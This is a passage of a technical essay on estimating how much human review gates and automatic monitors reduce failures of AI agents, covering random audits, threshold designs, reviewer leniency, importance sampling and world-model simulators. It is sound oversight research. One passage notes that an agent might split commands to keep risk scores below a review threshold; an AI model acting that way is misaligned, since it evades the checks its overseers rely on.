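The most direct way to fill these gaps is to make some of the decisions at random. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how the payments company Stripe does this for card fraud. Its model gives each payment a risk score, and Stripe blocks payments that score above 50. To find out how many of those are fraudulent, it can let a random 5% of them through. In Manapat's made-up example, 100,000 of a million payments score above 50, and 4,000 of the 5,000 that Stripe lets through turn out to be fraudulent. Each of these stands for 20 payments that scored above 50, so the model catches about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50, so the model catches 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%.

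Letting fraudulent payments through costs money, so Stripe prefers to vary the probability of allowing a payment with its score, allowing more payments just above the threshold and hardly any with scores near 100. The calculation still works because the log stores each payment's score, the probability of allowing it, the original and final decisions, and the outcome if there was one. Analysts then use the stored probabilities as weights, as the next section explains.

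With agents, it is much safer to send reviewers a random sample of the runs that the gate would have let pass than to let a random sample of risky actions skip review. No sensible company would let through a random 5% of production deletions, for example. The extra reviews take reviewers' time and may spoil a few runs. They supply the reviewed low-risk cases that the worked log lacks, but not unreviewed cases of actions that always get a review.

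The reviewer has to see the action before it runs and be able to stop it. Audits after the fact can find failures, but they don't measure whether review would have prevented them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checking whether people still understand research that AI systems have produced, recommends choosing some audits at random. It calculates that if a quarter of the audited work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At the 2% failure rate of the unreviewed low-risk runs in the worked log, the same chance would take 228 audits. Measuring the effect of review takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need about 2,300 reviewed runs and as many unreviewed ones.

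Random audits need the fewest assumptions of any method here, but reviewers can bias them by skipping audits on busy days or by reading more carefully when they know that a case is an audit. An analyst should check that the share of runs reviewed matches the audit probability recorded in the log, and that audited and unaudited runs have similar tasks, times of day and agent versions. A run drawn for audit should stay in the audited group even if nobody reviewed it, because dropping it brings back the selection bias that the random draw removed.

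### A score threshold that triggers review

Many gates select actions for review by a fixed threshold rather than at random. If every action with a risk score of at least 0.60 goes to a human, no score has both reviewed and unreviewed actions, so there is no overlap. But an action that scores 0.61 may differ very little from one that scores 0.59, so a sudden change in the failure rate at 0.60 probably comes from the review. Comparing failure rates just above and just below the threshold is called a *regression discontinuity* design.

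Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, apply it to classifiers that hand some cases to a human expert. Let K be the score, κ the threshold, and T equal 1 if the final prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The effect of deferral at the threshold is the jump

τ = lim E[T | K = k] as k falls to κ − lim E[T | K = k] as k rises to κ.

An analyst can estimate the effect of deferral at the threshold κ by fitting one line to the cases just above κ and another to those just below, giving nearer cases more weight, and measuring the gap between the lines at κ. The gap is the effect of deferral if the model's expected accuracy and the human's would each change smoothly across the threshold.

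When the model's predictions are available for deferred cases too, Palomba and colleagues don't need any of this and can compare model and human on the same cases. This is rarely possible with an agent, because finding out what it would have done means letting it act. Their data allow both calculations, so the results show how the jump relates to the average effect. They used 50,000 synthetic cases and four real datasets: 10,000 everyday images, 10,000 pictures of galaxies, 25,000 texts that might contain hate speech and 4,400 chest X-rays. They trained seven deferring systems on each dataset, kept a fifth of the cases for testing, and tried nine thresholds. The table gives results, in percentage points of accuracy, for the most accurate system on the synthetic data.

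| Share of cases the model keeps | Jump at the threshold | Average effect on all deferred cases | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −35.6 | +19.9 | 84.6% |
| 40% | −34.5 (not significant) | +35.3 | 90.0% |
| 50% | +28.8 (not significant) | +40.6 | 89.2% |
| 60% | +48.5 | +40.6 | 85.3% |

In the first row, the human handles four cases in five and beats the model on them by about 20 points on average, but does 36 points worse than the model at the threshold. The model handles these borderline cases well, so the system would improve if the model kept more of them. The jump therefore helps a company decide whether to move its threshold, but it is a poor guide to whether review is worthwhile overall. For example, a company that defers at 0.60 learns little from the jump about a volume deletion that scores 0.95.

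On the real datasets, most of the jumps were not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues suggest that this was because the test sets were too small and the human and model differed little near the threshold. Agent logs will often be too small as well. The worked log contains only 350 failures, and few of them would be close to any one threshold.

Nobody can confirm the smoothness assumption directly, but several checks can expose a violation. The analyst can look for a jump in the number of cases at the threshold, which might mean that someone, or the agent itself, is splitting up commands to keep their scores low. The analyst can also look for a jump in something that review can't affect, such as the type of task, or estimate effects at false thresholds, where there should be no jump because nothing changes. The galaxy data failed this last check and most of the tests for a jump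 in the number of cases, because the scores bunched around a single value, so there is little reason to trust the apparent finding that humans did worse there. With agents, the analyst should also check that nothing else changes at the threshold. If a high score also moves the command into a sandbox, the jump combines the effects of review and the sandbox.

If a company raised its deferral threshold from 0.60 to 0.80, runs that scored between the two got a review in one period but not in the other. Palomba and colleagues note that such data can extend the estimate to those scores, provided that the model is the same, the reviewers are similar and accuracy varies with the score in a similar way in both periods.

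### Stricter and laxer reviewers

Chance can also enter through the rota. If whoever is free takes the next request, similar actions reach reviewers who differ in how readily they block. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, explain how economists use such differences between judges, doctors and patent examiners. In an invented example, a strict reviewer blocks 30% of actions and 4% of the runs fail, while a lax one blocks 10% and 6% fail. The effect of blocking is the difference in failure rates divided by the difference in blocking rates:

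(4% − 6%) / (30% − 10%) = −10 percentage points.

If the strict reviewer blocks everything the lax one would, they disagree about 20% of actions. The whole two-point difference in failures then comes from those actions, where blocking lowers the failure rate by ten points. The result does not cover actions that both would approve or both would block. If every reviewer at a company would have approved the PocketOS deletion, comparing them would not show the effect of blocking it. The estimate also compares blocking only with approving. To estimate the effect of review itself, the analyst would need engineers who differ in how often they step in.

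This design reveals some outcomes that blocking would otherwise hide. As *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out, a case that has no outcome under one decision-maker might have had one under another.

The calculation rests on three assumptions. The first is that cases are assigned to reviewers nearly at random, at least within a team or shift. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues test this on 32,514 first patent applications by startups, checking whether applications sent to more lenient examiners already differed in characteristics such as venture capital funding. Of eight such characteristics, one differed significantly at the 5% level and none at the 1% level. A company could make the same check with task type and production access. If its strictest engineer always works the night shift, the assumption may not hold across shifts.

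The reviewer must also affect the outcome only through the decision to block. This condition fails if a strict reviewer also writes better instructions to the agent or takes an hour longer to answer. Finally, reviewers should rank actions by risk in roughly the same order and differ only in where they draw the line. Differences in skill make this doubtful, since some engineers reading shell commands may block many harmless actions and still miss a dangerous token. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite research in which skill accounted for about 40% of the variation in radiologists' leniency. They also cite evidence from panels of judges, where disagreements over ranking were common but too mild to distort the estimates much. Neither result settles whether engineers rank shell commands similarly enough.

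When a large team leaves each reviewer with few cases, a case's own decision noticeably changes that reviewer's measured blocking rate, which pulls the estimate back towards the naive comparison. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend calculating the rate without the case in question. In the patent data, the standard method gave standard errors three to four times smaller than their method did, which made the results look far more certain than they were.

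### Monitors run silently

A company considering an automatic monitor can run it without letting anyone see or act on its alarms. It can also run the monitor on old logs, if they contain everything the monitor needs. D'Amour contrasts this with human decisions, which nobody can replay. For example, once a loan officer has decided an application with AI assistance, we can't observe how the officer would have decided it without that assistance.

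Such a test shows how well the monitor separates bad runs from good ones. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a language model auditor on records of 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs. When the auditor examined every action, it flagged 81.5% of the unsafe runs and 11.8% of the safe ones. A version that examined only suspicious actions flagged 72.8% of the unsafe runs and 5.9% of the safe ones, with about 71% fewer audit calls.

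Suppose a monitor with the second pair of rates had run silently on the 9,000 unreviewed runs in the worked log, and treat "unsafe" as "failed". It would have raised alarms on about 213 of the 292 failures and about 514 of the 8,708 successes. The company would know that roughly 29% of alarms were on failed runs, but not how many of the 213 failures an intervention would have prevented or how many of the 514 successes it would have turned into failures. The company should also record when each alarm occurred, because an alarm raised after the deletion counts as a detection but could not have prevented the deletion. To measure the effect of acting on alarms, the company could send a random half of them to a reviewer before the action runs and leave the other half silent.

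## Reweighting logged runs to imitate a different oversight rule

When Stripe releases a random 5% of the payments it would normally block, each released payment represents 20 such payments. A similar weighting method, called *importance sampling*, can estimate how a different gate would have performed on runs a company has already logged. It gives more weight to runs where the old gate happened to make the same decision the new gate would make, and little or no weight to the others.

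### What has to be true of past decisions

The weights are valid only if past decisions to review depended only on recorded information and chance. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) calls this condition *sequential ignorability*. Among runs with the same recorded history up to a given checkpoint, the decision to review must be statistically independent of how each run would turn out with a review and without one.

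The condition holds automatically when a gate uses only a logged risk score and a random draw, but it usually fails when an engineer steps in on an unrecorded hunch. Namkoong and colleagues think it almost always fails when nobody knows the rule behind past decisions, and they add that even automated systems at technology companies use unlogged inputs. Logging more runs does not remove the resulting bias, though worst-case analysis can bound its size.

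### Why only the gate's decisions count

Let x₁, …, x_T be what is on record at each of a run's T checkpoints, including the action the agent wants to take, and let a₁, …, a_T be the gate's decisions to review or proceed. Under the behaviour policy b, the probability of a whole run is

P_b(run) = M(run) × b(a₁ | x₁) × … × b(a_T | x_T).

M(run) is the combined probability of everything the gate doesn't decide: what the agent proposes, how reviewers answer and how the software environment responds. If a new gate π leaves all of that alone, M(run) stays the same and only the other factors change. The expected failure rate under π is then

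Σ P_π(run) Y(run) = Σ P_b(run) w(run) Y(run),

where the sum covers all possible runs and

w(run) = [π(a₁ | x₁) / b(a₁ | x₁)] × … × [π(a_T | x_T) / b(a_T | x_T)].

The logged runs are a sample from P_b, so the average of w × Y over the log estimates the failure rate under π.

M has cancelled out, so the analyst doesn't need to know it. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) gives the general rule that calculating the weights requires only the factors that differ between the actual system and the imagined one. Its main example is a search engine's advertising system, where the weights for a new ad-scoring function can be calculated without a model of how users click. Similarly, an analyst of oversight doesn't need a model of the agent, the reviewers or the environment. The environment may even have hidden state, such as what the PocketOS credential gave access to, as long as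 the gate's decisions did not depend on it.

The cancellation fails when the new design changes something inside M. Many agents decide when to ask a human. To make such an agent ask more often, a company has to change the agent's instructions or model, which may also change the commands it proposes. The weight must then include the agent's own probabilities. Reviewers' answers can change too, because a tenfold increase in reviews leaves less time for each one. The weights are valid only if reviewers would answer as they did before.

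### Three rules on the worked log

In the invented example log, the gate sent half of the high-risk runs to review (800 of 1,600) and one in 42 of the low-risk runs (200 of 8,400). The example assumes that the gate picked runs at random within each label. The table shows the weight each kind of run gets under three target policies.

| Kind of run | Runs | Failures | Never review | Review high-risk only | Review everything |
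|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, reviewed | 800 | 56 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| High-risk, unreviewed | 800 | 128 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-risk, reviewed | 200 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| Low-risk, unreviewed | 8,200 | 164 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0 |
| **Estimated failure rate** | | | **4.24%** | **2.80%** | **1.96%** |

For the rule that reviews only high-risk runs, each of the 56 failures counts twice and each of the 164 counts 1.024 times. That makes 112 + 168 = 280 failures in 10,000 runs, or 2.80%, compared with 3.5% under the gate that produced the log.

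Reviewing the high-risk runs therefore takes 1,600 reviews per 10,000 runs and prevents about 144 failures, or one for every 11 reviews. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in the failure rate is about 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points.

Reviewing the other 8,400 runs as well appears to prevent 84 more failures, or one per 100 reviews, but this figure depends on very little data. Of the 196 failures estimated under "review everything", 84 (43%) come from just two observed failures, each counted 42 times. One more failure among the 200 reviewed low-risk runs would have raised the estimated failure rate from 1.96% to 2.38%. The 95% interval for the failure rate of reviewed low-risk runs is 0.1% to 3.6%, and this uncertainty alone puts the overall rate under "review everything" between 1.2% and 4.1%. The log therefore supports reviewing high-risk runs but doesn't settle whether to review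 the rest.

### How the weights grow with the number of checkpoints

The worked log has one checkpoint per run. Suppose instead that each run has three checkpoints and the gate picks 5% of cases at random for review at each. To estimate the failure rate with a review at every checkpoint, the analyst can use only runs that got all three reviews. Each of these runs has a weight of 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000. A log of 10,000 runs will contain 1.25 of them on average, with a 29% chance of containing none. If it contains exactly one, the estimated failure rate will be 0% if that run succeeded and 80% if it failed.

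This difficulty is worst for deterministic rules. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) explains that importance sampling amounts to selecting the past cases that match the proposed rule, and few cases match a deterministic rule at every step. A smaller change is much easier to evaluate. If the new gate raised the probability of review at each checkpoint from 5% to 10%, no run would have a weight above 8, and nearly all the log would remain useful.

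### Effective sample size

The usual measure of how much of a log remains useful is the *effective sample size*:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals the number of runs when all the weights are equal, and 1 when one run has all the weight. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes it as the number of fully informative examples that the logged data provide. It depends only on the weights, so an analyst can calculate it before looking at any outcomes and drop questions that can't be answered from the log.

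The worked log's effective sample size is about 8,470 of 10,000 for both "never review" and "review high-risk only", but 281 for "review everything". In the example with three checkpoints, the effective sample size is about 8,570 for the gate that reviews 10% of cases and about 1 for the gate that reviews all cases.

The effective sample size can be very low in studies of medical records. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated rules that choose among 25 combinations of drugs and fluids every four hours. On 500 patients, the paper's own rule had an effective sample size of 1.9, even with the ratio at each step capped at 20. A model trained only to imitate the doctors reached 2.46, because small differences from the doctors' choices multiplied over the course of treatment. In *Confounding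 Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, 44,894 patients gave an effective sample size of 94, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, had far better data, from a trial that randomized when to send phone notifications, using known probabilities. No weight exceeded 2.375, and the rule they selected had an effective sample size equal to 59% of the 10,470 decisions. Weighting single decisions instead of whole sequences also kept the weights small.

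More runs under the same gate improve a poor estimate only slowly. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) propose adding a limited number of test runs, targeted at situations that the new policy would often meet but the log rarely covers. Their method chooses these runs to minimize the average squared weight, which raises the effective sample size. It gave more accurate estimates than logs alone in two simulated environments and on driving data from Waymo. In the worked log, for example, reviewing 1,000 low-risk runs instead of 200 would have cut their weight from 42 to 8.4 and raised the effective sample size for "review everything" from 281 to about 1,360.

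### What better estimators can repair

The simplest way to handle huge weights is to clip them. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* sets weights above a limit to zero, then adds back the most that the discarded cases could have contributed. In the worked log, discarding the weights of 42 returns the estimate for "review everything" to a range of 1.1% to 85.1%, the same range as if nobody had ever reviewed a low-risk run. Clipping without adding back that maximum would give a precise estimate that is probably too low.

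*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. This keeps the estimate within the range of the observed outcomes and usually makes it vary less from sample to sample. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the method has some bias, which disappears as the log grows. Weighting this way doesn't change the estimate for the worked log, because the weights there already add up to 10,000. It also can't make up for missing data. If only one of the 10,000 runs was fully reviewed, the possible estimates change from 0% or 80% to 0% or 100%.

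*Per-decision importance sampling* weights each result only by the decisions made up to that point, because later decisions can't affect it. If the log records damage at the first of three checkpoints, that damage gets a weight of 20 instead of 8,000. The method has no advantage when the log records only whether the whole run succeeded.

A *doubly robust* estimator starts from a model that predicts outcomes, then uses the weighted runs to correct the model's errors. For a run with one checkpoint, the estimate is

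V̂(x) + w × (Y − Q̂(x, a)),

where Q̂(x, a) is the predicted failure rate after decision a, and V̂(x) is the average prediction under the new gate. If the model predicts well, the large weights multiply small errors. The name refers to the two chances of being right, since the estimate approaches the truth as the log grows if either the model or the weights are correct. For several checkpoints, Jiang and Li apply the correction backwards from the end of the run.

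Suppose a model predicts that 1.5% of low-risk runs fail when reviewed. That means 126 failures if all 8,400 are reviewed, and three among the 200 that actually were. Two of those 200 failed, so the correction is −1 × 42, which brings the figure back to 84 and the overall estimate to 1.96%. Any other single predicted rate for these runs would give the same result. The model can improve the estimate only by using details that the risk label omits, such as the type of command, to predict which runs will fail.

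Even a perfect model has limits. When nothing entitles the analyst to treat different histories as equivalent, Jiang and Li prove that the variance of any unbiased estimate, per logged run, is at least

Σ E[ρ²₁:₍ₜ₋₁₎ × Varₜ(V(sₜ))],

where ρ₁:₍ₜ₋₁₎ is the product of the ratios before step t, and Varₜ(V(sₜ)) is the variance that chance adds at step t to the expected final result. The sum runs over all the steps and the final outcome. In the example with three checkpoints, suppose that every fully reviewed run has a 2% chance of failing. The final outcome alone contributes 8,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 157. With 10,000 runs, the standard error is at least 12.5 percentage points, for a rate of 2%. Reducing it to half a point would take about 6.3 million runs.

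An analyst can get below this limit by accepting some bias or by making more assumptions, for example that runs with the same risk label are interchangeable or that hidden states follow a known structure. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) combines a model's predictions with weighted estimates in the proportion expected to minimise the total error. In the paper's simulations, this often reduced the squared error by orders of magnitude. However, when hardly any runs match the new rule, the combined estimate relies mostly on the model, which the analyst can do little to check against the log.

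None of these methods corrects for a hidden confounder, which distorts both the weights and the outcome model.

### When the language model changes too

If a company wants to know how a new language model would have performed under the old gate, the agent's probabilities no longer cancel, so the weight must include the probability of everything the agent wrote. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the new model gave each of 500 tokens a probability just 5% lower than the old model did, the weight would be 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or about seven in a trillion. Other texts would have enormous weights, but the log would be unlikely to contain any of them. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes the same problem in training language models, where a few samples dominate each update.

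Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, found that the importance weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude on four agent benchmarks. Weighted importance sampling relied on a single run, and doubly robust estimates reached 6 × 10²⁰ on HotpotQA, far beyond any possible score.

An agent's software can also alter what the model writes. In one logged run, the model wrote "go to garbagecan 1.", which was not an allowed command at that point. The software replaced it with the closest match it found, "go to cabinet 1". Computing the correct weight requires the probability of every text that the software would have turned into "go to cabinet 1", and nobody can list them all.

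Liu and colleagues avoid weights by training a *world model* on old runs to predict what an agent would observe next, then letting the new agent act in that simulation. Across six comparisons, the rank correlation between the predicted and real scores averaged 0.82, where 1 means a perfect ranking. Five of the comparisons ranked only five versions of an agent, which differed in how often they acted at random. The method is promising for choosing between agents, but these results don't establish that it can predict a failure rate.

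### OTROPE: matching texts by meaning

Another way to avoid vanishing probabilities is to compare what texts mean. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) estimates how highly people would rate a new model, using human ratings of an older model's responses. The method also requires responses from the new model, which don't need human ratings, and automatic judges that rate both sets of responses.

An *embedding* turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. OTROPE then uses *optimal transport*, a method for finding the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. It chooses weights that bring the old responses as close as possible to the new ones, with no need for either model's token probabilities. The estimate is

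average judge rating of new responses + Σ wᵢ × (human ratingᵢ − judge ratingᵢ),

where the sum covers the old responses and the weights add up to 1. This has the same form as a doubly robust estimator, with similarity of meaning in place of the ratio of probabilities.

Xiang and colleagues tested OTROPE on two collections of human preferences, RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena, by estimating how often people preferred the target's response to an opponent's. Each test used five small judge models and 1,400 or 1,600 rated responses from older or weaker models, such as Koala-13B. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, over ten repetitions when a small network learned how to combine the judges.

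| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True win rate | 87.0% | 84.3% | 75.5% | 60.7% |
| Importance sampling | 26.3 | 27.3 | 41.4 | 27.2 |
| Doubly robust | 12.9 | 12.5 | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Judges with unweighted correction | 10.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| OTROPE | 7.1 | 10.3 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as sole judge | 16.4 | 15.9 | 15.3 | 22.8 |

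OTROPE had the smallest error for every target, and with five small judges it did better than the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 used alone. Its error varied a lot between repetitions on RewardBench 2, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Token probabilities were unavailable, so the importance sampling and doubly robust rows use weights estimated by a classifier. When simple word counts replaced the embedding on Chatbot Arena, the doubly robust method won one of four comparisons and tied another.

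Even an error of one percentage point would matter for agents that fail on 2% to 4% of runs, as in the worked log. OTROPE also assumes that the judges make similar errors on texts with similar embeddings. Two delete commands that differ only in a volume's ID would have nearly identical embeddings, although one might erase a test copy and the other a company's live data.

So far the method covers only single responses, and Xiang and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work. A company can collect a new model's answers to old prompts without risk, but to collect an agent's second step it has to carry out the first, which could cause harm.

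## Estimating when the true state of the run is hidden

An agent's second step depends on what its first step did, and logs often record only part of that. How much the missing information matters depends on whether it influenced past oversight decisions.

If they did not, the log is *unconfounded*, and importance weighting gives the right answer on average, though the estimate may be too imprecise to use. Otherwise, the log is *confounded*, and the estimate is biased.

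Methods built for one case usually don't work in the other. Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues (2022), in *Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs*, point out that the standard methods for confounded logs assume that past decisions depended only on the hidden state, so these methods don't apply to a gate that reacts to a recorded observation.

### When the log records everything the gate used

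An analyst who could see the true state at every step could compare how often runs reach each state under the old gate and under the new one, instead of multiplying a ratio for every past decision. When the state is hidden, analysts usually substitute the whole history of observations and actions. *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* (Zhang and Jiang, 2024) shows that this substitute loses the advantage, because the ratio for a history is again the importance weight, with one factor for every past decision. Suppose the old gate reviewed a random half of cases at each of ten checkpoints and the new gate reviews them all. A fully reviewed history then has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, even if the environment has only two hidden states and the log contains many examples of both.

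One remedy is to ignore old decisions. Hu and Wager (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability*, weight each outcome only by the latest k + 1 decisions:

V̂ = average over runs and steps t of [π(a_t | x_t) / b(a_t | x_t)] × … × [π(a_{t−k} | x_{t−k}) / b(a_{t−k} | x_{t−k})] × Y_t,

where Y_t is the outcome recorded at step t. This works if the environment *mixes*, meaning that the influence of its earlier state fades. Formally, any difference between two starting points must shrink by a factor of at least e^(−1/t₀) at each step, where t₀ is the mixing time. The bias from ignoring older decisions then falls in proportion to e^(−k/t₀). The variance grows in proportion to e^(ζk), where e^ζ is the largest ratio that a single decision can have.

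With the best choice of k, the typical error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/(t₀ζ + 2)), where N is the total number of logged steps. Hu and Wager prove that no method can improve on this rate without further assumptions. Halving the error therefore takes 2^(t₀ζ + 2) times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary average. If t₀ is 3, this factor is about 17 when the new gate raises the probability of review from 5% to 10%, and about 2,000 when the new gate reviews everything.

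The mixing condition is plausible when an agent works through a stream of small jobs and someone soon fixes its mistakes. It doesn't suit irreversible actions. A deleted database is still missing after k more steps, but by then the formula no longer includes the decision that could have prevented the deletion.

### Using later observations in place of the state

With a visible state, an analyst can also avoid long products of ratios by learning a *value function*, V(S), which gives the expected total reward from state S onwards under the target policy. Uehara and colleagues adapt this idea to hidden states. They look for a function g of the next few observations and actions, F, whose average in each hidden state equals the value of that state:

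E[g(F) | S] = V(S).

Suppose reviewed runs fail 2% of the time when the task is easy and 12% when it is hard, and the software's next message is a warning in 20% of easy runs and 80% of hard ones. Let g be 15.33% after a warning and −1.33% otherwise. Then g averages 0.2 × 15.33% − 0.8 × 1.33% = 2% over easy runs and, by the same calculation, 12% over hard runs. The average of g over all runs is therefore the failure rate under review, and we can compute it without knowing which runs were hard.

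In practice the analyst doesn't know the rates for each hidden state and has to find g from the log. Uehara and colleagues show that g satisfies

E[ (π(A | O) / b(A | O)) × (R + γ g(F′)) − g(F) | H ] = 0

for every recent history H. Here O is the current observation, A the decision, R the reward at this step, F′ the future as seen from the next step, and γ the discount on later rewards. The equation contains the ratio for only one decision, so there is no long product.

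Solving the equation gives the right answer under three conditions. A function that satisfies it must exist, which generally requires that later observations carry enough information about the state. Histories must also differ enough in what they imply about the state, and the log must include the states and decisions that the new gate would lead to. The method covers gates that use only the current observation or a few recent ones, such as a gate based on the latest risk score.

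Zhang and Jiang found a gap in this result, which is that the values of g can themselves grow exponentially with the length of the run and bring back the original problem. In the example above, if warnings appeared in 45% of easy runs and 55% of hard ones, g would have to be 57% after a warning and −43% otherwise to represent failure rates of 2% and 12%.

Their 2024 paper rules this out with a condition called *outcome coverage*, which requires later events in logged runs to distinguish the hidden states well enough. A matching condition on the past, *belief coverage*, requires logged histories to lead to a wide enough range of beliefs about the state. If both hold, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the number of steps. Analysts cannot check either condition directly from a log, because both refer to the hidden state.

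### Gates that read the whole transcript

Many oversight designs fall outside these results because they use the whole run so far. For example, a gate might allow a deletion unless the agent had earlier taken a token from an unrelated file. A monitor that reads the full transcript also depends on the history, and so does the agent, since a language model generates each action from all the text in its context.

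Zhang and Jiang (2025) prove in *Statistical Tractability of Off-Policy Evaluation of History-Dependent Policies in POMDPs* that, for some history-dependent policies, any model-free method needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the run. They call a method *model-free* if it uses the target policy's action probabilities only for histories that appear in the log. This large class of methods includes importance sampling.

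The proof uses a simple environment. The agent chooses L or R at each step and receives a reward of 1 if its last choice is L. The behaviour policy chooses by tossing a coin. Until the last step, both target policies choose L as long as all earlier choices were L. At the last step, if all earlier choices were L, one policy chooses L and the other R, so their values are 1 and 0. They act identically after every other history.

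With 30 earlier choices, all of them are L in about one logged run in a billion. If the log contains no such run, a model-free method receives the same information about both policies and has to give them the same estimate. Nothing about the environment is hidden or unknown in this example, so an analyst could get both values right by running each policy in it.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that every estimate for a transcript-reading gate is bad. A real gate will usually treat similar transcripts similarly, and an analyst can base an estimate on this assumption. But the assumption can fail in the cases that matter most, where one unusual earlier step changes the gate's decision.

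### Fitting a model of the environment

A software gate can process any transcript, including one that never occurred. An analyst can therefore fit a model of the environment to the log and run the new gate inside it. Zhang and Jiang analyse the simplest version, in which the analyst takes a list of candidate models and picks the one that makes the logged runs most probable.

They prove that the data requirement grows only polynomially if the list contains the true environment, the log records the probability of every decision, no probability is close to zero, and the logged histories satisfy belief coverage. The proof also requires either that each observation is informative about the current state by itself, or that later observations supply that information and the old gate used only the current observation.

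A longer list of candidates can make the problem worse. In another of their examples, the true environment has a single state before the last step, and a final choice of L leads to a good result. One candidate model stores all past choices but otherwise behaves like the true environment. A second candidate is the same, except that choosing R at every step also leads to a good result. The logged choices were made by coin toss, and the target policy always chooses R. The two candidates fit the log equally well unless it contains a run that chose R every time, but the first gives the target policy a value of 0 and the second gives it a value of 1. A neural network that reads the whole history could make the same mistake as the second candidate, so a good fit to old runs is weak evidence about a very different gate.

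Zhang and Jiang left open the case in which the old gate used the history and only later observations reveal the state. Luo, Zhou and colleagues settled it in *Revealing After Overwriting* (October 2026) by proving that every method can need exponentially many runs. They mention concurrent work by Jajoo (2026) on the same question.

In this construction, the first step sets a hidden bit to 0 or 1. At each step before the last, the behaviour policy overwrites the bit with probability 3/4. The target policy never overwrites it, and the final reward depends on it. Two environments differ only in how the bit is first set, which makes the target policy worth 1/4 in one and 3/4 in the other. Only runs in which the behaviour policy never overwrote the bit help tell the environments apart, and with H steps their share is 4^(−(H−1)). With ten steps and fewer than about 50,000 logged runs, every method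 has at least a 3/8 chance of missing the target policy's true value by more than 1/8 in one of the two environments. With fifteen steps, the same is true for fewer than about 52 million runs.

Something similar can happen when reviewers restart an agent's sandbox whenever a run looks odd. The restart erases the effects of the agent's first steps, so the log contains little evidence about what would have happened under a gate that let the run continue. Luo and colleagues show that recording the evidence before it disappears can solve the problem. If, in a fixed share of runs, a sensor of known accuracy reads the bit before it is overwritten, the number of runs needed no longer grows with their length.

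A sensor with an unknown bias doesn't help if it reads the bit only before the bit is overwritten. Readings taken afterwards, when the analyst knows how often the bit should be 1, reveal the bias and make the early readings useful. A company could apply this by saving a credential's permissions before every rollback and running the same permission check on test credentials whose permissions it already knows.

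### A learned simulator for language-model agents

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues published a world model intended to do this for language-model agents. Their method queries the new agent for what it would do after simulated histories, so the theorem about model-free methods doesn't apply.

Each simulated step begins with an observation, such as a web page, encoded as a list of numbers. A component called a projector converts the list into input the agent can read, and the agent chooses an action. The simulator then predicts the next observation by *diffusion*, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages. Other parts of the simulator predict the reward and whether the run ends. The estimate is the average total reward over many simulated runs.

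Diffusion produces the whole observation at once, whereas a simulator that writes text token by token can make an early mistake that distorts everything after it. Liu and colleagues also train the encoding on the logged runs, because an ordinary text embedding may place two observations close together when they differ only by a "not". The prediction depends on what usually followed in the log, the action just taken, and which futures fit the way the new agent tends to act.

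The benchmarks were HotpotQA, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (science tasks in a text world) and WebShop (online shopping). In most comparisons, the five versions of the agent replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their actions with random ones.

| Comparison | Versions ranked | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one agent | 5 | 0.90 | 0.11 to 1.00 |
| HotpotQA, two agents | 10 | 0.81 | 0.23 to 1.00 |
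| ScienceWorld | 5 | 0.82 | 0.00 to 1.00 |
| ALFWorld, first training round | 5 | 0.67 | −0.91 to 1.00 |
| ALFWorld, third training round | 5 | 0.80 | 0.11 to 1.00 |
| WebShop | 5 | 0.90 | 0.11 to 1.00 |

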